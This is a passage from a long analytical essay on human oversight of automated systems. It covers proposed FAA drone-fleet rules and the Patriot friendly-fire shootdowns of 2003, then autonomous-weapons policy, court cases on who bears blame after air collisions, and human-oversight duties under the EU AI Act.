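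In *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper calls the FAA's proposed framework a corporate responsibility model because the operating company, rather than an individual, would be mainly responsible for safety and for following the rules. Smaller and less risky operations would need only a permit. Those with larger fleets or heavier, faster drones would need a certificate, a training programme and a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks. Companies would report losses of control and failures of their data services to the FAA.

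The Orlando case shows why this shift makes sense. The pilot entered the wrong settings, but only the company could require a second person to check them. In Arizona, the company decided how often crews looked for cranes. Someone who watches dozens of drones fly routes the company planned has little influence over most of what can go wrong, so it would be unfair to hold that person mainly responsible.

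The flight coordinator is the weak point, and may be the last person able to stop a bad flight. A certificate means that someone outside the company has tested the pilot. It also gives the pilot some independence, because they can refuse a flight to protect it. In Melbourne, even a licensed pilot gave in to time pressure and a senior colleague. A coordinator qualified only by the employer's training would find it harder to halt a day's deliveries.

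Under its proposed rule, the FAA would decide case by case how many drones an operation may fly at once. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that some experts find the proposal inconsistent on supervision because it lets one supervisor oversee a fleet only in selected situations. Deciding case by case is reasonable when drones differ so much, provided the FAA asks companies both how much attention each drone needs on an average day and what one supervisor will do when the whole fleet has the same problem.

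### Still a proposal

Part 108 is not yet in force, so companies still need waivers or exemptions. Congress had given the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule, but the agency missed the deadline, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). On the morning of 8 December, the text was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July. Nobody outside the government can therefore be sure what has changed since the proposal.

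In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comment on which aircraft must give way to which and on how aircraft should make themselves electronically visible, signalling that these parts of its proposal are the most likely to change. More than half of the roughly 3,100 earlier comments discussed right of way, according to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026).

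Under the proposal, drones would give way to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position. An aircraft that does not broadcast would generally have to give way to the drone. The exceptions are aircraft taking off or landing at airports and heliports, flights in the controlled airspace around busier airports, and flights over the most densely populated areas.

AOPA, which represents private pilots, wants to keep the current rules, which give priority to the less manoeuvrable aircraft. It also wants drones to be required to detect every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts its position. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) argues that many of the provisions "severely endanger" crewed aircraft at low altitude, where the association's crop-sprayers work.

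Operators answer that sensors able to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position are expensive and unproven in value, while portable transmitters for crewed aircraft could be cheap. The trade association AUVSI mainly wants the rule finished. In *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, it argues that waivers have made it hard for companies to expand and that companies have planned around Congress's deadline.

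The pilots have the better argument about giving way, because a pilot can't yield to something he hasn't seen, and a delivery drone is much harder to spot than the lit airliner that the helicopter crew in Washington failed to find. The rule could settle fault after a collision without doing much to prevent one. Operators are more convincing about transmitters, since a cheap device on every low-flying aircraft would protect its pilot from all drones that can receive the signal. The FAA considered requiring ADS-B transmitters below 500 feet but decided against it because of the cost to pilots.

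In *Transforming Aviation* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a gap in the planning. GAO recommended that the FAA set out specific steps, with technical milestones and clear roles for government and industry, to ensure that drones can communicate with other aircraft and avoid them. The Department of Transportation agreed.

### Europe keeps a duty to stop the flight

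European Union rules from 2019 also make the company responsible for a risky operation. It has to assess the risks, write the procedures and, in most cases, get authorisation from a national authority. It must also name a competent remote pilot for each flight, and that pilot has a personal duty to end the flight if continuing would endanger people or other aircraft. If the drone flies autonomously, the company has to assign each of the pilot's tasks to a person or a system in every phase of the flight.

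The EU's rules for drone traffic in busy areas, called *U-space*, took effect in 2023. Countries can designate zones where every drone flight needs authorisation from a traffic service, which checks it against other planned flights. Crewed aircraft that enter these zones without a controller's service must transmit their position. This is stricter for pilots than the American proposal, which lets them fly without transmitting if they give way to drones, but it applies only in designated zones.

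The European approach supports the person at the screen better because it includes an explicit duty to stop, which an employee can cite when under pressure from a client, a schedule or a chief executive. Naming a pilot does not, however, give that pilot more time or a better view of 500 drones, and the Melbourne show also had a named pilot. The FAA could add a duty to stop for flight coordinators to Part 108 and keep the company responsible for everything else.

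## Weapons under human supervision: Patriot in 2003 and armed drones since

Delivery companies hope one person can watch a fleet of drones and step in when something goes wrong. Armed forces have supervised air-defence missiles in much the same way since the 1980s. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft while its crews were supervising it.

An attack has six steps, each carried out by a person or a machine: finding a possible target, identifying it, selecting it, approving the attack, guiding the weapon and, if necessary, stopping it.

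| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Drone that locks on to a chosen target | Weapon that selects its own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Crew and analysts search the video | Pilot searches the video | Software searches an area |
| Identifying | Crew and analysts judge what they see | Pilot judges what is on the screen | Software compares sensor data with stored criteria |
| Selecting | A person picks the target | Pilot marks the target | Software picks the target |
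| Approving | A commander clears the strike | Pilot or commander, before the lock | A commander approves the mission without knowing the exact target |
| Guiding | Crew hold a laser on the target, and the missile follows it | Software steers after the lock | Software steers |
| Stopping | Crew can move the laser away | Pilot can abort while the radio link lasts | A supervisor can abort if there is a link and enough time |

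Patriot does not fit neatly into one column, because its crews can choose how much of the work to leave to the software.

### Two ways to run a Patriot battery

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. Software classifies whatever the radar detects, and the operators add what they know from elsewhere. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes: semi-automatic, in which the system fires only when an operator authorises it, and automatic, in which it fires unless an operator halts it. Switching from semi-automatic to automatic moves the system from level 5 (approval) to level 6 (veto) on Sheridan's scale.

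John Hawley, an army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Engineers had adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and when the army introduced it in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for people to work through each step, so crews switched to automatic. The army came out of the war very confident in that mode. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on it, but the army then reduced its crews' training and experience.

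### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. The software had mistaken the descending Tornado for a missile, partly because of its flight path. The software's criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were so broad that the Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

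The software also took into account that the aircraft had not identified itself. Military aircraft carry a transponder called IFF, for "identification friend or foe", which replies to a coded signal. The Tornado's did not reply, probably because its power supply had failed. Like the Legacy's pilots over Brazil, the crew did not know their transponder was not replying. They could have followed a procedure for returning without IFF if they had been warned.

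The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They launched, as their self-defence rules allowed. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but had not practised spotting false alarms.

The Patriot crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no wider picture of the airspace, and the inquiry thought that having one would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, though the codes would not have helped if the Tornado's whole IFF system had lost power.

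The American investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British list of causes is more useful because transponders fail from time to time, and a battery that treats every silent aircraft on the wrong path as a missile will eventually shoot down an aircraft.

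### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before each launch. They had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the software could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire.

On 2 April, Patriot operators saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. According to Hawley, this was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

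This was mode confusion, as in the Arizona drone crash. The order was harmless in semi-automatic mode but caused a launch in automatic mode. The standby rule, which commanders had added as a safeguard, made the order necessary.

*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004), a newspaper article reposted by the AI Incident Database, gives a different version of the first error, in which the radars detected the aircraft itself. One battery mistook it for a missile and told the command centre, which also designated it as one. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading towards its own position. Each report made the other units more confident. But the second report added little evidence, because both batteries used the same kind of system, much like NATS's software and its backup in 2023.

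### How often the system was wrong

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American batteries, two of them against friendly aircraft.

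share of sorties that ended this way = 2 ÷ 41,000 ≈ 0.005%

share of engagements that hit a friendly aircraft = 2 ÷ 11 ≈ 18%

Eleven engagements are too few to give a precise rate. Still, the two figures show how crews could have good reason to trust the system, yet be badly wrong to trust it when firing. As with conflict alerts, real threats were so rare that even very rare mistakes made up a large share of the engagements. A false conflict alert, however, takes up only a few seconds of a controller's time.

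### Why the veto was not control

At every stage, someone had the formal power to refuse the launch or stop the missile. To use that power, an operator at the battery that shot down the Tornado would have had to discount the symbol on the screen and the missing IFF reply, and go against what the army had taught about trusting the system. The operator had a minute to do this and believed that a missile was about to hit the battery.

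The operators had little basis for questioning the software's conclusion. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that their training had not covered this. The army's board of inquiry criticised that training as "rote drills" and thought the system too lethal for crews prepared to such a limited standard. Drills teach operators what to do once a target is classified as hostile, but do not help them much in judging whether the software has classified it correctly.

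It was also hard for the operators to stay alert. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Fitts had warned against this kind of monitoring job in 1951.

Patriot already operated under a requirement for "positive human control", but Hawley complains that nobody ever clearly defined the term. In practice it could mean little more than having somebody at the console. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. An army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and I find him persuasive, because commanders had left the batteries in a mode where an order to get ready could fire a missile.

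The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also called for better identification friend or foe (IFF) systems and protected corridors for returning aircraft. The corridors may be the best of these ideas because they reduce the number of friendly aircraft that a battery can mistake for a target.

More human control can also weaken a defence, however. After the second shooting, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask for permission. In Hawley's view, the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war, and it was lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. He still supports automatic operation against a *saturation attack*, in which so many missiles arrive at once that people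 cannot keep up.

The U.S. Army reported in December 2004 that it had changed Patriot's software and tactics and added satellite radios, which gave battalions better contact with higher command. Crews also learned to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar errors recurred in tests when crews encountered something new.

In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg also shot down a friendly aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, over the Red Sea. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the crew had trained too little with the rest of the strike group, and that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

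### Kabul: people at every step

People are involved throughout an attack by a remotely piloted drone, and they usually have far more than a minute to decide. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Americans had watched a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing that its driver was preparing a bomb attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

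Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike and found no violation of the law. He blamed mistakes in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for an existing belief). Intelligence reports had led the team to expect an attack involving a white Toyota, so ordinary errands looked to them like preparations. The video showed a child near the target about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss at the time.

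Adding more people gives little protection if they all start from the same explanation of what they are watching. Said suggested giving somebody the job of challenging that explanation, which would probably help more than another approval from within the team.

The team in Kabul had hours, but the same mistake is easier to make when time is short. The U.S. Department of Defense (2016) investigated coalition air strikes near Dayr az Zawr in Syria, in which US aircraft took part, and found that people had misidentified the targets. It concluded that their interpretation was reasonable given the information and the short time they had, and that nobody had deliberately disregarded the procedures.

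### Ukraine: carrying on after the link is lost

Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. The signal is often weakest just before impact, when the drone flies low and buildings or hills get in the way. *Machine-vision guidance* is meant to steer the drone through that last stretch. The pilot finds a vehicle on the video and marks it. Software then looks for the same shape in each new frame and keeps the drone heading towards it, even if jamming cuts the link.

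The pilot has therefore found, identified, selected and approved the target, but can no longer stop the attack once the link fails, even if the vehicle turns out to be an ambulance or the software starts following a different vehicle.

By 2025 the technology was used widely enough to attract large orders. That July, the software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, had reported in March that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones successfully engaging their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

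An improvement is plausible, because a drone that keeps steering after it loses its link should hit more often than one that does not, but the size of the improvement is much less certain. Bondar's figures do not come from a controlled trial with the same pilots, targets and jamming, and they do not show how often the software hits the wrong thing. Manufacturers and military units also have good reason to publicise hits and not misses, and a video of a successful strike seldom proves whether the pilot or the software was steering at the end.

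Evidence for drones that choose their own targets is weaker still. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say such drones have already been used in a few places, though not widely.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

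The directive does not require a person to approve each target. How much human judgment is "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the circumstances. A commander who sends a weapon to attack warships in an empty stretch of sea for one hour might exercise enough judgment beforehand, while the same weapon near a busy port would need closer supervision. Campaigners generally prefer the term "meaningful human control", which they intend as a stricter standard.

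The directive requires senior officials to review most weapons that select their own targets, before development and again before use. A drone that locks on to a target its pilot has chosen counts as semi-autonomous and does not need this review. The directive also exempts supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or saturation attacks, an exemption that would probably cover a Patriot battery.

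The flexibility is defensible, since no single level of supervision suits both a missile defence system and a drone over a city, but Patriot crews shot down two aircraft under a similarly vague requirement. The directive also requires realistic testing, trained operators and controls that show clearly what the weapon is doing. These more practical requirements address the causes of those shootings more directly than the famous phrase does.

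No second revision appears to have followed the one in 2023, though people are asking for one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls for updated definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but its approval does not make them law.

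### The UN talks in 2026

International talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Decisions require consensus, so any one of these countries can block an agreement.

On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on elements for a possible treaty. The group described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without an operator's intervention. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!, points out that the word "capable" is broad. A sensor that merely could supply data to such a weapon might count as part of it. The word might also cover a Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode, because the battery can fire on its own once somebody changes the setting.

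More than 70 states were willing to start negotiations from the group's text (Automated Decision Research, 2026, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador then suggested giving the talks until 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

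The convention's review conference ended on 21 November with less than that. Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not agree that it would be binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also attributes the weaker text to opposition from the United States and Israel.

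Supporters of a binding rule argue that nobody can hold a machine accountable for a killing, and that governments should act before these weapons become too common to regulate. Acting early also matters because a country whose rivals let software choose targets will feel military pressure to do the same.

The countries developing the weapons want more freedom to do so, but their case against restrictions rests on more than self-interest. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, whatever weapon an army uses. A ban would be hard to verify, since a drone that follows a marked vehicle and one that chooses its own target may differ only in their software. A rule requiring a person to approve every shot could leave a base defenceless against a saturation attack.

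The last objection justifies only an exception for missile defence. A treaty could allow automatic fire at incoming missiles but require a person to select any target likely to have people in it. But both aircraft in 2003 would have fallen under the exception, because the software had classified them as missiles. The treaty would therefore also need standards for testing, training and keeping friendly and civilian aircraft out of the way.

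Verification is the more serious obstacle, because inspectors can count missiles, but a government could install forbidden software on thousands of permitted drones overnight. A binding rule would still give soldiers grounds to refuse an unlawful order and make it riskier for companies to sell such software openly. Its supporters could also negotiate outside the convention, as governments did with the 1997 treaty against landmines. They would probably get a stricter text, but without the signatures of some of the countries most likely to build the weapons.

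## Who is held accountable

Courts have differed widely on who is responsible for accidents in which people and automatic systems both went wrong. A Swiss court convicted managers, while Brazilian courts convicted pilots and controllers. In Washington, the US government has admitted liability for its employees' actions. Diplomats in Geneva are still arguing over the similar question of who would answer for a killing by an autonomous weapon.

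### Four purposes

Safety investigators explain what happened, civil courts decide who must compensate the victims, and criminal courts decide whether anyone deserves punishment. Regulators and companies try to prevent a repeat. Each of these tasks can involve different people. An explanation includes factors that were nobody's fault, such as radio interference. Compensation requires someone with a legal duty and enough money, and punishment requires a person who did something culpable. Prevention depends on whoever can change the equipment, staffing or route, even if they did nothing wrong.

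The law partly separates accident prevention from blame and compensation. Under ICAO's rules, safety investigators work only to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. American law bars lawyers from using the NTSB's final report as evidence in a suit for damages, although they can use much of the factual material behind it.

An explanation can still reflect the interests of whoever gives it. The NTSB listed the FAA's placement of the helicopter route first among the causes of the Washington collision. The US Army's own investigation, completed in May 2026, called two broken radio transmissions the key factor, according to Claims Journal's *Army Report Cites Systematic Failures in Helicopter And Jet Collision* (2026). It also criticised the FAA's controllers for non-standard wording. But the Army also faulted itself, reporting that many of the battalion's helicopters had no TCAS, that crews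 often flew less than their required minimum hours, and that poor maintenance had stopped the helicopter in the collision from broadcasting its position.

### Überlingen: managers, a state and two manufacturers

The controller on duty during the Überlingen collision never stood trial. In February 2004, before the BFU published its report, a Russian man killed him. AVweb's *Four Managers at Swiss ATC Facility Convicted of Manslaughter* reports that the man had lost his wife and two children in the collision.

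In September 2007 a court in Bülach, near Zurich, gave its verdicts on eight employees of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company. Swissinfo describes them as middle managers, a controller and four technicians, all accused of negligent homicide. The court convicted four. Three managers received suspended one-year prison sentences, according to DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007). The fourth person, who was in charge of maintenance work on the control equipment, received a fine of 13,500 francs and 90 days in jail. The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* gives the fine as 150 francs. Both reports probably describe a single penalty, since Swiss courts can set a fine as a number of daily payments:

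90 days × 150 francs = 13,500 francs

The managers had blamed the controllers for unprofessional conduct. The court held that the managers had a duty to keep two controllers at work, and that a second controller would have prevented the collision. The presiding judge, Rainer Hohler, added that none of the accused could excuse himself by arguing that somebody else might have prevented it. This is a good answer to a defence available in almost every accident with many causes, where each person who could have prevented it can point to the others.

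In July 2006, a German court in Constance had already held Germany liable to compensate the airline that lost the Tupolev. The court found that Germany had never validly transferred the "sovereign task" of securing its airspace to Switzerland, as DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006) reports. Germany appealed, and the two sides settled before a higher court ruled. The Constance ruling explains almost nothing about why the aircraft collided, because one controller would still have been working at two desks that night even with a valid treaty.

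In Barcelona, relatives of some victims also sued Honeywell and ACSS, the American companies behind the TCAS units. Spain's Supreme Court upheld damages against both in January 2015. Suppliers can therefore be liable even when investigators attribute an accident mainly to people and procedures.

### Brazil: the people closest to the collision

After the collision over the Amazon, Brazilian prosecutors charged the Legacy's two American pilots and several controllers. In October 2010 a military court convicted one controller, sentenced him to 14 months and acquitted four others. In May 2011 a civilian federal judge cleared that controller and convicted one of his colleagues. The judge let the colleague do community service instead of serving three years and four months in prison.

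The same judge sentenced the pilots to four years and four months, which he also converted to community service. An appeal court upheld their convictions in 2012 but shortened the sentences. The pilots had returned to the United States in December 2006 and did not go back to Brazil to serve their sentences.

No court convicted the designers of the display that replaced the cleared altitude with a planned one, or the officers who ran the control centre. Victims' families sued ExcelAire, Honeywell and other companies in New York, but in 2008 a judge dismissed the cases without deciding whether the companies were at fault, because he thought Brazil was the better place to hear them.

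### Washington: an admission with limits

In December 2025, the United States (2025) answered a lawsuit brought for the estate of Casey Crafton, a passenger, and admitted that it had owed the victims a duty of care, breached that duty and thereby caused the accident. Under American law, the government replaces its employees as the defendant in such suits, so the controller does not have to pay damages personally.

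Associated Press' *U.S. government admits negligence in DC midair collision that killed 67 people* (2025) reports that the government accepted liability partly because the controller had broken the rules on visual separation. The admission in the government's filing is narrower than this suggests. The government admits that violation, but in the paragraph on individual failures it bases its liability on the helicopter pilots' failure to see and avoid the airliner. It denies the other allegations in that paragraph, including a claim that controllers failed to resolve the conflict alert.

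The government also denies that the court has jurisdiction over all the negligence claims, probably because American law protects it from suits over many policy decisions. The placement of a helicopter route might count as one. If so, the families could win compensation for the crew's mistake without the court ruling on the decision the NTSB considered most important.

The government says others share the liability, and admits only that the airliner's pilots also failed to stay vigilant. American Airlines and PSA, the regional airline that operated the flight, have asked the judge to dismiss the claims against them. According to Chiem (2026), in *American Airlines, PSA Eye Exit In DCA Midair Collision Suits*, American argues that it met federal safety standards and that the families should mainly pursue the government. The families' joint complaint names no equipment supplier as a defendant.

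There were about two dozen lawsuits over the helicopter-jet crash above the Potomac River when the US admitted liability (Bloomberg Government, *US Admits Liability in Chopper-Jet Crash Over Potomac River*, 2025). The judge set the trial for April 2027 (The Independent, *Trial date set for deadliest US air disaster*).

| | Überlingen | Brazil | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line staff | Court acquitted the controller who was on a break | Courts convicted two pilots and, in separate trials, two different controllers | Government answers for its controller and helicopter crew |
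| Managers | Court convicted three, plus the person in charge of maintenance | No convictions | No personal liability in the families' suits |
| Suppliers | Spanish courts held two companies liable | New York judge dismissed the suits without deciding fault | Not defendants in the joint complaint |
| State or airline | German court held Germany liable; the case was later settled | Families' suit against ExcelAire dismissed in New York | Government admits liability; airlines dispute theirs |

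### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people tend to blame the nearest human operator for the failure of a system that the operator barely controlled. The operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish drew on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

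A case fits her description only if the operator had little control and still took most of the blame. The Brazilian case comes closest, because the controllers were working with a misleading display, yet only controllers and pilots went on trial. But both groups had some control. The pilots could have noticed that their transponder was off, and controllers who no longer knew the Legacy's height could have moved the other aircraft.

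The Swiss verdicts don't fit the pattern of blaming the person closest to the accident. *Four guilty of manslaughter over air crash* (Paterson, 2007) reports that the court convicted managers who had not been working that night and acquitted others, including the controller who had been on his break. The verdicts are an imperfect test, because the controller closest to the accident was dead and nobody can know whether prosecutors would have charged him. The pattern is much clearer outside the courtroom, where managers blamed the controllers and a bereaved father killed the one who had been left alone at the screen.

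In the Washington case, the government attributes its own fault mainly to a helicopter crew and a controller, as Elish would expect, but the government itself will pay.

Her idea works better as a warning about how organisations describe accidents than as a prediction of what courts will do. Three cases are too few to show how often operators are unfairly blamed. The idea can also be used to excuse operators who were at fault, such as the drone pilot in Arizona, who skipped a checklist that would have kept the engine running.

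### Is there a responsibility gap?

Elish was concerned that the wrong person gets the blame, but the philosopher Andreas Matthias had already argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes there may be no right person to blame. We normally hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could foresee and control it. The maker of an ordinary machine can do both, and an operator who misuses it becomes responsible instead. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its own behaviour, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that blaming either of them would be unfair.

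None of the three collisions fits Matthias's argument. TCAS and the Brazilian display followed fixed rules, and investigators could work out why they behaved as they did. Responsibility was hard to assign because many people had contributed to each collision. The argument would fit some agents being trained on simulated British airspace better, because they learn by trial and error.

The usual reply is that a company or commander can be answerable for an error without having foreseen it, because they know the machine is unpredictable and choose where to use it, what limits to set and who will watch it. Employers already pay for many mistakes by employees whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. A new EU product liability law, covering products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts consider the effects of its continued learning when deciding whether it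 was defective. The proposed American rules for drone fleets would also put the main responsibility on the operating company.

This reply is convincing for compensation but less so for punishment. A company can pay for an error that nobody could have foreseen, but a court should not imprison an engineer for one. A commander who sends a weapon into a crowded area knowing that it confuses buses with tanks is to blame for that decision. But if he tested the weapon properly and used it carefully, and it still made a mistake, he may owe an explanation without deserving punishment. Victims may want somebody punished even when nobody is guilty enough, a problem the philosopher John Danaher calls a *retribution gap*.

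### Two conditions for meaningful control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say what kind of control would prevent such gaps in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They proposed two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

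Neither condition requires a person to press a button. This matters in cases like the British Tornado shot down by a Patriot battery, whose crew did decide to fire.

The crew fired to stop enemy missiles, but they had an equally strong reason to spare friendly aircraft. The software classified the aircraft by its flight path and silent transponder rather than by whether it was an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft. Tracking the crew's reasons is partly a matter of degree, because the same type of system responded correctly to ballistic missiles in that war.

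The tracing condition was also not met at the console, because the operators knew they were responsible for launching but did not know the software could make this kind of mistake. Others in the army had seen it do so in tests. Applying the condition therefore means looking at the officers who could have passed that knowledge on or kept the battery from operating without it.

This is more demanding and more useful than asking whether a human was "in the loop". But it is hard to turn into a test that a system can pass before anyone uses it, because designers would have to decide whose reasons count when people disagree and how much an operator must understand.

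### Just culture

Investigators learn much of what they know from people who admit mistakes. The Army instructor told the NTSB about reporting traffic before he could see it. He would have had good reason to keep quiet if he had expected to lose his licence or go to prison.

*Just culture* is the aviation industry's name for a compromise on accountability. Under an EU regulation from 2014, employers should not punish staff for actions or decisions that match their experience and training. The protection does not cover gross negligence, deliberate violations or destructive acts. The regulation also leaves national criminal law in place, so a prosecutor can still charge someone whose employer has promised not to punish them.

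Denmark went further in 2001 with a law that protects controllers who report their own errors. Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, received about 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The increase is strong evidence that fear had been suppressing reports, but it does not show that accidents became less likely, because someone also has to act on the reports. There were 85 near misses around Washington's airport in the three years before the collision. According to the Army's investigation, an Army and FAA working group on helicopter incidents in the area did not discuss near-miss reports.

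It is also hard to decide where the protection ends. Skipping a check may be an honest lapse, a habit that managers tolerate, or recklessness, and it can look worse once people know it ended in disaster. Sidney Dekker has therefore argued that the important question is who gets to decide. A court is independent but may not know what is normal in a control room, while an employer knows but has its own reasons to blame or protect an employee.

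Many victims' families object that just culture puts the industry's need for information ahead of their right to justice. They can feel excluded even when a court convicts people, as happened in the Swiss trial. Caucasian Knot's *Relatives of the victims of the Boden Lake tragedy are dissatisfied* reports that the court saw no need to hear the relatives or their lawyers. The relatives also thought suspended sentences were lenient for 71 deaths.

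I think the objection is strongest when the protection extends from front-line staff to the organisation. A controller who reports an error needs protection so that others will report theirs, but a company that tolerated one-person night shifts for years has no comparable claim to it. Protecting the controller still allows full compensation, a public explanation and a hearing for the families. It does deny them punishment for an honest mistake, but that seems justified if the reports prevent other deaths.

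### What Article 14 requires

The cases so far concern responsibility after an accident. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties beforehand for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
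- remain aware of their own automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

Another article requires the organisation using the system to give this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The list addresses many of the failures in earlier accidents, but awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since even training does not prevent the bias. A stop control is also of little use for an agent guiding fifteen aircraft.

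The EU AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in managing road traffic, because a failure could endanger many people. Software that detects stopped cars and closes motorway lanes would probably qualify in an EU country, but the Act does not apply to English motorways.

Article 14 does not apply directly to AI in aviation safety equipment, because civil aviation already has its own certification system under EASA and lawmakers wanted to avoid overlapping approvals. Instead, the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules, and EASA's proposed rules for trustworthy AI are part of that work. The exemption does not cover everything an aviation company does. An AI system that selects applicants for controller training, for example, would fall under the Act's ordinary rules on recruitment.

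The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. National security remains the responsibility of individual EU countries, and the lawmakers considered international law a better framework for weapons. Article 14 would therefore not apply to a future system like Patriot, although its operators may have the least time to exercise control.

In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk road-traffic systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In aviation, the timing depends on when the Commission adopts the separate rules.

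### Assigning duties before an accident

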